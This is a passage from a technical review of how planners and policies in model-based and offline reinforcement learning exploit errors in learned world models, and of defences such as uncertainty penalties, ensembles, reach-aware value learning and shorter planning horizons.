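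| Task | Actions per step | Steps planned | Numbers in the plan | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 | 30 | 180 | 13 |
| Reactor | 3 | 300 | 900 | 30 |

This estimate is rough, since it treats the model as linear and its errors as equally large everywhere. But it fits the reactor result, where the planner clearly exploited the model even though the reactor has only three valves. The three tasks also differ in other ways. Boney and colleagues note that the Cartpole model was very good after a few episodes and that the optimised plans stayed close to the training data, so there may have been little error to exploit.

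### A penalty for unfamiliar plans

Learned models err most where they have little training data, so an ideal defence would add α·log p to a plan's score, where p is the probability of seeing such a plan in past experience and α sets how much familiarity counts. Boney and colleagues simplify this by summing log p(x) over short windows x of consecutive observations and actions.

Gradient ascent does not need p itself, only the slope of log p, which is the direction in which a window becomes more familiar. A *denoising autoencoder* can supply this. It is a network that receives a recorded window with random noise added and learns to output the original. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best possible denoiser is

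g(x) = x + σ² × (slope of log p at x),

where p now describes the noisy data. The correction g(x) − x therefore points towards familiar windows and is proportional to the slope. Boney and colleagues subtract its squared size from the score:

G_penalised = G − α × (sum over windows of ‖g(x) − x‖²)

For example, suppose a window is a single number, the recorded values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is 0.5. The best denoiser then multiplies its input by 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. It moves a value of 1 to 0.8, for a penalty of 0.04, and a value of 5 to 4, for a penalty of 1. The second value is five times as far from the centre of the data and gets 25 times the penalty.

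For the reactor, each window held five successive sets of readings, each with ten measurements and three valve settings. A sudden jump in a valve setting could therefore make a window unfamiliar even if each setting was ordinary on its own. With the penalty, the plan brought the plant to its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the conventional controllers did, and the real run stayed close to the predicted one.

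### Whether a planner can exploit the penalty

The autoencoder is also an imperfect neural network, so a planner might find windows that the network wrongly treats as familiar. Boney and colleagues raise this objection but argue that planning will not exploit the autoencoder's errors because, unlike most models of probability, it represents the slope of log p explicitly. Their reasoning seems to be that a network trained to output log p can be accurate at the recorded points and still have erratic slopes between them, and gradient ascent follows the slopes.

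This answer applies only to the version of the method that treats the autoencoder's output as a constant when calculating how to change the plan. Boney and colleagues tried that version, found no benefit and used the simpler penalty instead. The simpler penalty's gradient also runs through the autoencoder, so gradient ascent can follow the autoencoder's quirks. The cross-entropy method uses only the size of the penalty, not its gradient.

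Even a perfect denoiser can fail to penalise a value unlike the data. Suppose that the recorded values form two equal clusters, well separated around −1 and 1. A value of 0 is unlike anything in the data, but by symmetry the best denoiser returns 0 for it, so the penalty is zero. Near this point, the simpler penalty pulls the plan towards 0, whereas the version that treats the denoiser's output as constant pushes it towards the nearer cluster. Something similar could occur in walking, where a step with either foot works but a compromise between them does not. Boney and colleagues mention the walking example as a general difficulty for trajectory optimisation.

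Their evidence that the penalty works therefore comes from the experiments rather than the argument. The penalty correlated with the model's errors in plots of single plans, and the penalised planners did well in every environment. But they did not test whether a much longer search would find plans with large model errors and a low penalty.

The penalty also discourages useful new behavior. When Boney and colleagues used it from the start of training, Half-cheetah learned to run within a couple of episodes but stopped improving after about ten, and it had still not matched PETS after 300. Adding random noise to the actions improved final performance, which suggests that too little exploration was at least part of the problem.

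### Ensembles

The other common defence is to plan with several models at once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* describes PETS, which trains five networks, each on its own random sample of the recorded steps. Each sample is as large as the full set but drawn with replacement, so it leaves out about 37 per cent of the steps. The networks' predictions tend to be similar near the data and to differ far from it.

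To evaluate a plan, PETS simulates it from 20 copies of the current state and assigns each copy to one of the networks, either for the whole plan or anew at every step. It then averages the predicted scores without subtracting anything for disagreement. Suppose that a sound plan scores 30 under all five networks, while a faulty one scores 100 under one network and 0 under the others. The faulty plan averages 20, so the planner rejects it. But if the mistaken network had predicted 200, the faulty plan would average 40 and win. An ensemble also gives no protection against errors that all its members share.

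Each network also predicts how uncertain the next state is, but outside the training data this estimate can take any value. It sometimes fell to zero or grew towards infinity, so the PETS implementation keeps it within the range seen in training. In tests on four simulated tasks, ensembles of such networks did best on all but Cartpole, and single networks that didn't estimate uncertainty generally did worst.

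In the Half-cheetah experiment, this defence worked with one optimiser but not the other. All three models were PETS ensembles, and the cross-entropy method did well with them, but planning with Adam failed completely.

### Gradient-based planning since 2025

Many recent world models, like the learned copy of Doom, compress each image into a list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predict how this state changes. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted final state is closest to the latent state of a goal image. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) measured the transfer gap for such a planner, defined as the true final distance to the goal minus the predicted distance. On a maze task with 50 test problems, the gap grew during gradient-based planning, but there was almost no gap with the cross-entropy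 method.

They tried two ways of retraining the model. The first ran the planner's own plans in the true simulator and added the results to the training data, but this did not improve gradient-based planning. The second, adversarial training, found the small changes to actions and latent states that most increased the model's error and trained the model to predict correctly despite them. This smoothed the model's response to its inputs, and gradient-based planning then matched or beat the cross-entropy method on six simulated tasks and a real-world dataset, in a tenth of the time.

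Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026) found an even more direct exploit in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*. Their planner, GRASP, adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions and penalises any mismatch with the model's predictions. The optimiser can therefore change a state in ways that no action could. For states far from the goal, the researchers found tiny changes that made the model predict that doing nothing would reach the goal.

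GRASP therefore uses only how predictions respond to changes in the action and ignores how they respond to changes in the input state. Psenka and colleagues prove that if a differentiable score ignores the state in this way, physically consistent plans cannot be its only optima. To compensate, GRASP rewards every predicted step for being close to the goal and occasionally runs a few small steps of ordinary gradient-based planning. According to the paper, GRASP raises success rates by up to 10 per cent in less than half the computing time.

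The cross-entropy method can also exploit model errors. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The standard search solved 39 per cent of 148 problems with a single plan, although it had solved more of them earlier in the search. The cause was a fault in the recordings, where an action of one unit moved the agent two units in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model therefore underestimated how far actions moved the agent, and the search exploited this by choosing actions that were too large.

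Tian and colleagues repaired the planner with a different kind of penalty. The model predicts one state for every five actions. A small additional network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them, and a plan loses score if its actions don't add up to that estimate. This penalty raised success from 39 to 76 per cent. Penalising disagreement in an ensemble of five predictors reached only 61 per cent, perhaps because all five had learned from the same faulty positions.

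This penalty has weaknesses similar to those of the denoising penalty. Doubling the rounds of search lowered success on Wall from 76 to 65 per cent, so a long search still found some plans that passed the check but failed in reality. On tasks where the unmodified planner rarely exploited the model, the penalty gave no significant gain and sometimes lowered success, in one case from 67 to 52 per cent.

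### Replanning as a defence

Replanning protects an agent more when the agent can recover from a bad start. On Wall, with a shorter search, the first plan solved 54 per cent of the problems and a second plan raised this to 88 per cent. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, replanning raised success only from 64 to 70 per cent. With a bad plan, the arm can drop the cube far from its target, which may be harder to undo than walking to the wrong place.

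Replanning can also make exploitation worse. To save time, planners usually start each search from the previous plan, shifted by one step. Boney and colleagues point out that this gives each action more rounds of optimisation. With their settings for Half-cheetah, an action enters the plan 30 steps before the robot carries it out and gets ten rounds of Adam at every step, so it can get about 300 rounds in total. Each new plan starts from the true state, but the search starts from a sequence of actions that may already exploit the model.

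*Dream-MPC* (2026) searches far less. A trained policy proposes five plans, and the planner improves each with a single gradient step. It gives the previous plan a weight of only 10 per cent when preparing the next. On Acrobot, the two-link pendulum for which the predicted and actual returns nearly agreed, it used 75 model predictions per action, while a cross-entropy planner used 120,000.

This small amount of search may explain the agreement at least as well as the paper's explanation, which is replanning and a short horizon (15 steps here). The task may do so too, because Acrobot, like Cartpole, has only one action dimension. The plan is therefore just 15 numbers, and a single gradient step cannot move them far from the policy's proposal.

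The Acrobot comparison did not use Dream-MPC's penalty for uncertainty, which is part of another version of the method. That version trains several networks to estimate the return beyond the end of the plan and lowers a plan's score when their estimates differ. Removing the penalty from a fully trained agent changed the results only slightly on three of four tasks and improved them on the fourth, pressing a button. Adding it to a different planner, TD-MPC2, cut the average return on eight humanoid robot tasks from 761 to 166, almost entirely because of one reaching task.

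*Dream-MPC* does not compare predicted and actual returns on the humanoid tasks, where a plan needs 61 numbers to specify the action at each step. A small difference between the two returns on those tasks would be much stronger evidence that gradient-based planning can avoid exploiting its model.

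## Policies trained in models of recorded data

A planner that replans observes the real state after every action, so it can discover some of its mistakes. In *offline reinforcement learning*, however, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot test actions in the real environment until training ends. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) recommend this approach in *MOReL* for fields such as healthcare and industrial automation, where an expert has to oversee any untested action. Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from recorded play under the same restriction.

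The model-based version first trains a network on the recordings to predict the next state and the reward. The policy then repeatedly acts in this model, usually for a few steps at a time from recorded states, and trains on a mixture of recorded and imagined steps. Unlike DreamerV3, an offline learner doesn't act in the real environment during training, so it can't discover that a behavior succeeds only in the model. Each round of imagined steps adds more examples of that behavior succeeding.

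A policy that stayed close to the recordings would avoid this, but it could do little better than whoever made them. In 2020, two groups independently proposed letting the policy go beyond the recorded data but penalizing it for doing so.

### Charging for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, started from an exact formula for the transfer gap. Let V be the real value of a policy from a given state. For each step in the model, let G be the average V of the next states that the model predicts, minus the average V of the next states that would really follow. Then

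return in the model − real return = γ × (discounted sum of G over the steps taken in the model).

An error therefore matters only as far as it changes the reward the policy can still earn. In a model of a maze, G is zero if a wall is the wrong colour but large if a wall beside the goal is missing.

Nobody can compute G without knowing the real transitions. Yu and colleagues replace it with an estimate u(s, a) of how wrong the model might be when the agent takes action a in state s, and train the policy on a reduced reward:

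r_penalised(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

If the uncertainty estimate u is never below the model's true error and the penalty weight λ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised model cannot exceed its real return, apart from chance variation. The trained policy's real return can then be lower than any other policy's by at most 2λ times the uncertainty that the other policy accumulates. The policy that produced the recordings accumulates little uncertainty, so the trained policy should perform about as well or better.

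In theory, with rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty weight λ is 99, so a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities lowers the reward by 0.99 per step, about as much as the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues choose λ by hand. They set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no guarantee.

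MOReL uses a cut-off instead. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions for the same state and action:

disc(s, a) = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖

If this exceeds a threshold, the model sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step.

This example uses invented numbers and no discounting. One ten-step plan earns 1 per step and stays where the networks nearly agree, with an uncertainty of 0.1 per step. A second plan does the same for eight steps and then enters a region without recordings. There the model predicts a reward of 5, with an uncertainty of 3, for each of the last two steps. In reality, those two steps earn nothing.

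| Scoring | Plan that stays near the data | Plan that leaves the data |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10 | 18 |
| MOPO, λ = 1 | 9 | 11.2 |
| MOPO, λ = 2 | 8 | 4.4 |
| MOReL, threshold 1, κ = 5 | 10 | −2 |
| Reality | 10 | 8 |

The penalty reverses the choice at λ = 2 but not at λ = 1, and without real trials it is hard to tell which setting is right. A large enough prediction error can also outweigh MOPO's penalty. If the model predicted a reward of 12 instead of 5 for each of the last two steps, the second plan would win at λ = 2 by 18.4 to 8. MOReL avoids this because its cut-off replaces the false reward, however large it is. However, the cut-off also ends any plan that passes briefly through unfamiliar states, while MOPO lets a policy take a few risky actions and return. Neither method detects an error that all the networks share, and both would have rejected the second plan even if its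 rewards had been real.

### What the penalties achieved

Yu and colleagues compared MOPO with MBPO, the same procedure without a penalty, on twelve simulated-robot datasets from the D4RL benchmark. MOPO had the higher average on eleven, though results often varied widely across the six training runs. They also tested two tasks that did not appear in the recordings. In one, a four-legged robot recorded running straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. The best recorded episode scored 2,312 points under the new reward, while MOPO averaged 2,531 and MBPO only 14. In the other, a Half-cheetah recorded while running had to jump as it ran. MBPO did much better on this task, averaging 2,971 points, but MOPO averaged 4,017. The best recorded episode scored 1,809.

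Kidambi and colleagues tested their learner without its cut-off on four simulated robots. It did about as well as some earlier offline methods, but on three of the robots its real return could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates, which they attribute to over-exploitation of the model. With the cut-off, the real return rose almost steadily, and the return in the model never exceeded it by much.

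MOReL's proof is less reassuring than these curves. Even if the starting states are known exactly, it allows the return in the model to exceed the real return by up to 2γRα/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest reward and α is the largest model error that the cut-off allows. With γ at 0.99, R at 1 and α at 0.01, the bound is 198, while all possible returns lie between −100 and 100.

Both ideas remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to PPO, a common policy-gradient method, for use on real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends imagined episodes when they enter regions where the model is unreliable, and shows that this amounts to planning in a MOReL-style model where HALT gives zero reward.

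### The edge-of-reach problem

If model errors were the only problem, a perfect model should give the best results. Anya Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty drops to zero, and one experiment covers all the methods because they become the same unpenalised procedure.

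The table uses D4RL's scale, on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy, "mixed" recordings come from that policy's whole training history up to that level, and "medium-expert" recordings combine the medium ones with those of a fully trained policy. The penalised method is MOBILE, the strongest of its kind at the time. RAVL is the fix that Sims and colleagues propose.

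| Robot and recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Halfcheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
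| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

The abstract's claim that existing methods "completely fail" with the true dynamics holds for five of the nine datasets. There is a partial loss on two others, and on the remaining two, both Halfcheetah datasets, the change is within the noise.

Sims and colleagues blame the short imagined episodes. In these methods, a second network estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action a in state s, and learns by the update

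Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and π(s′) the action that the policy would choose there. Suppose that imagined episodes last five steps and that a certain state is exactly five steps away from the nearest recorded one. The policy can reach it only on the last step, so the state appears on the right-hand side of the update but never on the left. The training uses its value to correct other values and never corrects the value itself. Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*.

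If the network overrates such a state, the policy learns to head for it, because the policy favours actions with a high Q. The error also raises the estimates for earlier states. With γ at 0.99, an error of 100 at the fifth step adds about 96 to the estimate for the first state that the policy reaches.

The failure also occurred in an experiment where the agent was a point on a plane and each action moved it by a chosen amount. Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. Then the policy began to aim for edge-of-reach states, which it had never acted from, and after 160 rounds it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary one. Supplying the correct values at those states alone, 0.4 per cent of the states used in training, solved the problem completely.

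RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) does not need the correct values. It trains several Q-networks, ten in most of the experiments, and every update uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. The estimates differ more for edge-of-reach states than for states from which the policy has acted, so taking the lowest mainly reduces the values of edge-of-reach states. With learned models, RAVL performs about as well as the best penalised methods, and it still works with a perfect model.

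### How much of model exploitation this explains

A failure under the true dynamics cannot be a simulator exploit, because the simulator has no faults. (One could count the Q-network as part of the simulator, since it stands in for the rest of the episode, but then the fault lies in the estimated values rather than in the physics.)

On D4RL, this failure probably accounts for most of what earlier papers called model exploitation. Sims and colleagues found that unpenalised policies did not collect inflated rewards in learned models. On three datasets, their rewards averaged 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96 per step, compared with 5.01, 2.44 and 3.96 under the true dynamics. Yet the Q-values grew beyond ten billion, which would have required rewards of around a hundred million per step.

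The penalties may have helped by accident, because models are more uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. MOPO's penalty correlates with the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks, but only at 0.27 to 0.49 on the three datasets checked, so the penalties are at best a rough substitute for that disagreement.

The explanation does not cover every case. Sims and colleagues note that models for the main D4RL tasks are highly accurate over short episodes, which leaves little to exploit. On a harder benchmark with camera images, they kept an uncertainty penalty alongside RAVL because it improved the results. The Doom controller and the chemical reactor planner had no Q-network, so their failures came from the models. It is less clear whether the explanation applies to MOReL's unprotected learner, because Kidambi and colleagues trained it with a policy-gradient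 method rather than the procedure that Sims and colleagues tested.

### Repairing the model from preferences

Penalties and cautious value estimates steer the policy away from doubtful regions but leave the model unchanged. RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, trains the model itself on a judge's choices between pairs of imagined moves. The judge, a program in the experiments, picks the more realistic move in each pair.

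Suppose the model gives probability p₀ to one outcome and p₁ to another. RENEW treats the chance that the judge prefers the first as

P = p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

If the maze model assigns probability 0.6 to passing through a wall and 0.3 to staying put, then P for staying put is 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3), or one third. When the judge picks staying put, training raises the probability of staying put relative to passing through the wall. For longer segments, p₀ and p₁ are each the product of the probabilities of all the moves in the segment, but in the experiments each segment was a single move.

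RENEW selects questions about the states where an ensemble of three networks disagrees most, retrains on the answers, and measures the disagreement again before the next round. Bhamidipaty and his co-authors compared this with asking about randomly chosen states. They tested both methods on small puzzles, including mazes, sliding tiles and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and on two simple control tasks.

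The table gives the percentage of moves that the maze models predicted correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Maze size | Before repair | 1,600 answers, random states | 1,600 answers, RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

On Sokoban, 100,000 answers about random states made the model worse, while the same number of answers to questions chosen by RENEW cut its error by about a third. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random questions let faulty imagined moves overwrite things the model had already learned correctly. RENEW lost its advantage on the control tasks under the setting that worked best for both methods. On Acrobot, the error was 15.1 with random questions and 18.6 with RENEW.

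Learning physics from preferences also takes many answers. A model trained from scratch needed about a million to reach an error comparable to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded moves. Repairing a pretrained model is a more realistic use, but the number of answers allowed in the maze was still large. A 20 by 20 maze has at most 1,600 combinations of position and move, so there were enough answers for one about each, although the judge gave three about every combination that came up.

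Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not train a policy in the repaired models. If 5 per cent of the moves in the largest maze remain wrong, that could be as many as 80 moves, any of which might allow an exploit. If all three networks make the same error, it is also unlikely to be selected for judgement.

### Robot policies trained in generated video

In robotics, the learned model is now often a video generator. The policies are typically *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short series of arm movements. During training, the generator takes a starting image and the policy's movements and produces the frames that should follow. The policy responds to the last frame, and the process repeats until the task ends. A reward model, often a general vision-language model, then judges from the frames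 whether the task succeeded.

An episode in the learned model can start from a single image, which makes the task easy to vary. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports that training on new instructions and on images with added distracting objects improved performance on a real robot.

An imagined success can be false because the generated video is wrong or because the judge scores it wrongly. *WoVR* (2026) identifies errors in the video as the central difficulty, since generated videos can look plausible while breaking the laws of physics, and the policy then learns from impossible successes. *VLAW* (2026) traces part of this problem to training data that consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Suppose the gripper closes just beside a cup. If closing the gripper almost always led to lifting in the training videos, the generator may show the cup rising anyway, with every movement looking ordinary,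 and the policy has no reason to correct its aim. Dreamer 4's designers took precautions against the same bias toward success.

VLAW's remedy is to run the policy on the real robot, label each attempt as a success or failure, and retrain the video model on both. It also uses the labels to retrain the vision-language model that serves as the judge, which was not accurate enough without them.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced VLAW on a rotation task in an ordinary simulator, measured success over 100 episodes at each stage, and found that the policy got worse. The generated videos did not always show the movements that the actions specified. Such a mismatch can mislead a policy even without any exploit. If the action is to move left but the video shows the arm moving right to a successful grasp, the policy learns to move left when it should move right. The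 paper therefore checks that imagined episodes match their actions and make progress on the task before training on them.

*HaWMPO* (2026) is more like MOPO. A separate model rates how reliable the generated frames are, given the actions, and training lowers the reward for badly hallucinated segments. *WoVR+* (2026) reports that too much randomness in a policy's actions makes its movements jerky, which worsens the hallucinations. Randomness helped in the learned copy of Doom when Ha and Schmidhuber added it to the model's predictions instead of the player's actions.

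### Success in the generated world and on the robot

Training in generated video can improve real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) tested a policy on four physical tasks, first after imitation learning alone and again after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model.

| Task | Imitation only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% |
| Duck | 95.0% | 100.0% |
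| Push-T | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Cup | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The strongest competing policy averaged 61.4 per cent. These figures come from trials on the real robot, so false successes in the model cannot inflate them, but they also don't measure how many of the imagined successes were false.

*WorldSample* (2026) keeps the real robot acting during training and supplements its steps with generated ones. It reached 95 per cent success with half as many real steps on an insertion task and a third fewer on a sorting task. The pretrained video model predicted poorly in the robot's own setting until the researchers retrained it on the robot's attempts.

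Other studies run the same policy on a real robot and in a learned model, then compare the results. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did this for three existing policies on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, with five real and eleven generated attempts for each combination of policy and task. The tasks were easier in both of the video models it compared than on the robot. One model tracked the differences between policies more closely than the other, but with five real attempts, a single attempt can shift an average by up to 20 percentage points.

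Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their video model ranked policies correctly, although it reproduced arm movements much better than contact with objects. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise concludes that success rates in generated video do not always match real ones but are useful for comparing policies.

These comparisons are stronger evidence that a model can evaluate existing policies than that it is suitable for training new ones. A model may rank existing policies correctly and still be wrong about those produced by reinforcement learning inside it, because that training favours behaviour whose performance the model overestimates.

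*PlayWorld* (2026) reports that training a policy in a video model trained on a robot's unsupervised play made the policy's grasps more stable on the real robot. Hallucinations did less damage than one might expect. The paper's hypothesis is that random variation between generated videos exposes the policy to more situations, helping it cope with unfamiliar starting positions. With prolonged training, however, the policy could gradually learn to exploit mismatches between the video model and the robot. Its results in the model then seemed to improve while its real success rate fell, much as the real return of MOReL's unprotected learner fell after a few hundred updates.

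## How the length of the plan affects exploitation

Looking further ahead can lead a policy to a model's errors, just as prolonged training can. Suppose a learned model of a maze omits a wall 50 moves away. A planner that counts only the next ten rewards has no reason to head for the gap, but one that counts the next hundred may well do so. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call this failure *planner overfitting* in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The planner tailors its behaviour to errors in the model, much as an overly flexible curve fits the noise in its data.

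Plan length can mean how far ahead rewards matter (set by the discount factor), how many steps the planner simulates, or how far away the goal is. The theory mostly concerns the discount factor, whereas the recent experiments vary the number of simulated steps or the distance to the goal.

### More policies can look optimal

Nan Jiang and co-workers quantified the effect of the horizon in 2015 by counting the policies that could be optimal for a task with fixed rewards under any possible transition model. At a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts, so the only optimal policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, and no error in the transitions can change that. As the discount factor rises, it matters more where each action leads, and different transition models make different policies optimal. The number of these policies can grow to |A|^|S|,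 where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. This includes every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, which is 1,024 policies for two actions and ten states.

Jiang and co-workers also proved a bound, which Arumugam and colleagues restate, for a planner that estimates the transitions from data and then plans with a shorter horizon than the task's own. Let H be the task's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), and h the horizon that the planner uses. With probability at least 1 − p, the planner's real return falls short of the best possible return by no more than

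R(H − h) + 2Rh² × √(ln(2|S||A|N/p) / 2n).

Here R is the largest reward (no reward is negative), n is the number of recorded samples of each action in each state, and N is the number of policies on the list at horizon h.

The term R(H − h) bounds the reward a planner can lose by discounting more heavily than the task does. The planner ignores H − h steps and can miss at most R on each.

The rest accounts for model error. The square root measures how far estimates from n samples can be from the truth, and halving it takes four times as much data. The horizon is squared because a longer run has more steps at which the model can be wrong, and each error can affect more of the later rewards. N appears because with more candidate policies, chance errors are more likely to make one of them look better than it is. The factor of 2 is there because the model may overestimate the policy the planner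 picks and also underestimate the best one.

The table gives the bound for ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and a task discount factor of 0.99. Throughout, p is 0.05 and N is at its maximum of 1,024.

| Planning horizon | Short-sightedness alone | Total, n = 10,000 | Total, n = 100,000 | Total, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 95.2 | 91.7 | 90.5 |
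| 20 | 80 | 100.9 | 86.6 | 82.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 180.5 | 91.3 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 521.8 | 165.0 | 52.2 |

The best of these five horizons rises from 10 to 20 to 100 as the data increase. The upper limits on the loss are of little use as forecasts, because every possible return lies between 0 and 100, so a limit of 180 is higher than any loss that could occur.

In this example, the loss from model error depends far more on the horizon, which is squared, than on the length of the list. Raising N from 1 to 1,024 increases the loss by only 43 per cent, whereas lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 multiplies it by 10,000. Because the loss shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data, n, a horizon ten times as long needs 10,000 times as much data to keep the loss constant.

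### Random problems with ten states

In practice, an intermediate horizon can be best with far less data than the bound suggests. Arumugam and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jiang and co-workers on randomly generated problems with ten states and two actions. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, with random probabilities, and rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1.

The researchers generated 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 and 50 trajectories. Each trajectory consisted of ten random actions from a random starting state. The smallest datasets therefore held 50 steps, an average of 2.5 for each combination of state and action, and the largest held 500, an average of 25. The researchers estimated a model from each dataset, planned in it with discount factors between 0 and 0.99, and measured the resulting policy's loss in the true problem.

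The loss followed a U shape, with its lowest point at an intermediate discount factor. With more trajectories, the best discount factor rose.

Arumugam and colleagues also estimated how the number of possibly optimal policies grows with the discount factor γ. They fixed the rewards and drew random transition models until 5,000 draws in a row produced no new optimal policy. The count rose gradually, roughly as 11e^γ − 10, from 1 policy at γ = 0 to about 20 at γ = 0.99. This is far below 1,024, but the estimate may be too low for long horizons because they computed each policy with ten rounds of value iteration, which looks only ten steps ahead.

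### Random actions as a shorter horizon

Planning with randomised actions had a similar effect. The planner looked for the best policy given that, at every step, a random action would replace its chosen one with probability ε. An intermediate ε gave the lowest loss, and the best ε fell as the data increased. The curves were almost the mirror image of those for the discount factor.

A step in the paper's proof may explain why. To bound the reward lost to randomness, the proof counts no reward from the first random action onwards. The run then continues past each step with probability 1 − ε, which has the same effect as multiplying the discount factor by 1 − ε. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.1, the product is 0.891, and the horizon shrinks from 100 steps to about 9. Arumugam and colleagues likewise suggest that random actions may simply shorten the effective horizon, since they make distant states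 less predictable.

Random actions also disrupt exploits that need an exact sequence of actions. Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature setting had a similar effect by adding randomness to the model's predictions.

A more general theorem covers both methods. If a planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies, its loss is at most the loss caused by the restriction plus twice the model's largest error in estimating the value of any policy in the set. Shrinking the set can increase the loss caused by the restriction, but it cannot increase the largest error. Arumugam and colleagues found the same trade-off when they limited the size of a policy network.

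### The safe horizon

Jiang's bound limits how much a planner can lose, while a theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* limits reversals, in which two policies rank in one order in the learned model and in the opposite order in the real world.

Let d be the largest error that the model makes about a single step. For a given state and action, the error is the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any group of next states, so d lies between 0 and 1. Let e be the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate, with rewards between 0 and 1. No pair of policies can then differ by more than e in one direction in the model and by more than e in the other direction in reality, provided that the planning horizon does not exceed

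H = ((1 + e) + √((1 − e)² + 4e/d)) / 2.

With e at 1, the largest reward available in one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√d.

| Largest one-step error d | Safe horizon for e = 1 | Corresponding discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 4 steps | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.99 |

Planning about ten times as far ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. A designer who tolerates larger reversals can also plan further ahead. With the model error d at 0.01, raising the tolerated reversal e from 1 to 10 extends the safe horizon from 11 steps to 37.

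The formula comes from a worst case. Suppose a run earns 1 at every step in reality, but the model wrongly gives each step a probability d of leading to a dead state with no further reward. The real value is 1/(1 − γ), and the value in the model is 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)). Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr showed in 2024 that a one-step error of d can change a policy's value by at most the difference between these two. If one policy is better than another by more than e in reality but worse by more than e in the model, the errors in their values must add up to more than 2e, so at least one error must exceed e. Setting the difference equal to e and solving for the horizon gives the formula.

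The earlier example with the actions left and right reaches this limit exactly. Its one-step error is 0.1, its horizon is 10, and its two policies have values of 10 and 5.26, a difference of 4.74. Putting e = 4.74 and d = 0.1 into the formula gives a safe horizon of 10. With any smaller tolerance e, a horizon of 10 would exceed the safe limit, and the example would contain a forbidden reversal.

Learned models are unlikely to meet the conditions for long horizons. DreamerV3's discount factor corresponds to about 333 steps, and with e = 1 the formula would require a one-step error below one in 110,000. The theorem does not strictly apply to DreamerV3, since it assumes finitely many states and actions and an agent that observes the full state.

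A single bad prediction can also spoil the guarantee, because d is the largest error for any action in any state, including states that no sensible policy would visit. If a network is completely wrong about one action that never appeared in its training data, d is 1, and the safe horizon for e = 1 is 2 steps. Beyond the safe horizon, some pair of models with the same one-step error would have a large reversal, but the model at hand may not.

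### Why some reversal is unavoidable

If the designer tolerates no reversal, e is 0 and the safe horizon is one step. Only immediate rewards count at that horizon, so an error in the transitions can't affect the ranking.

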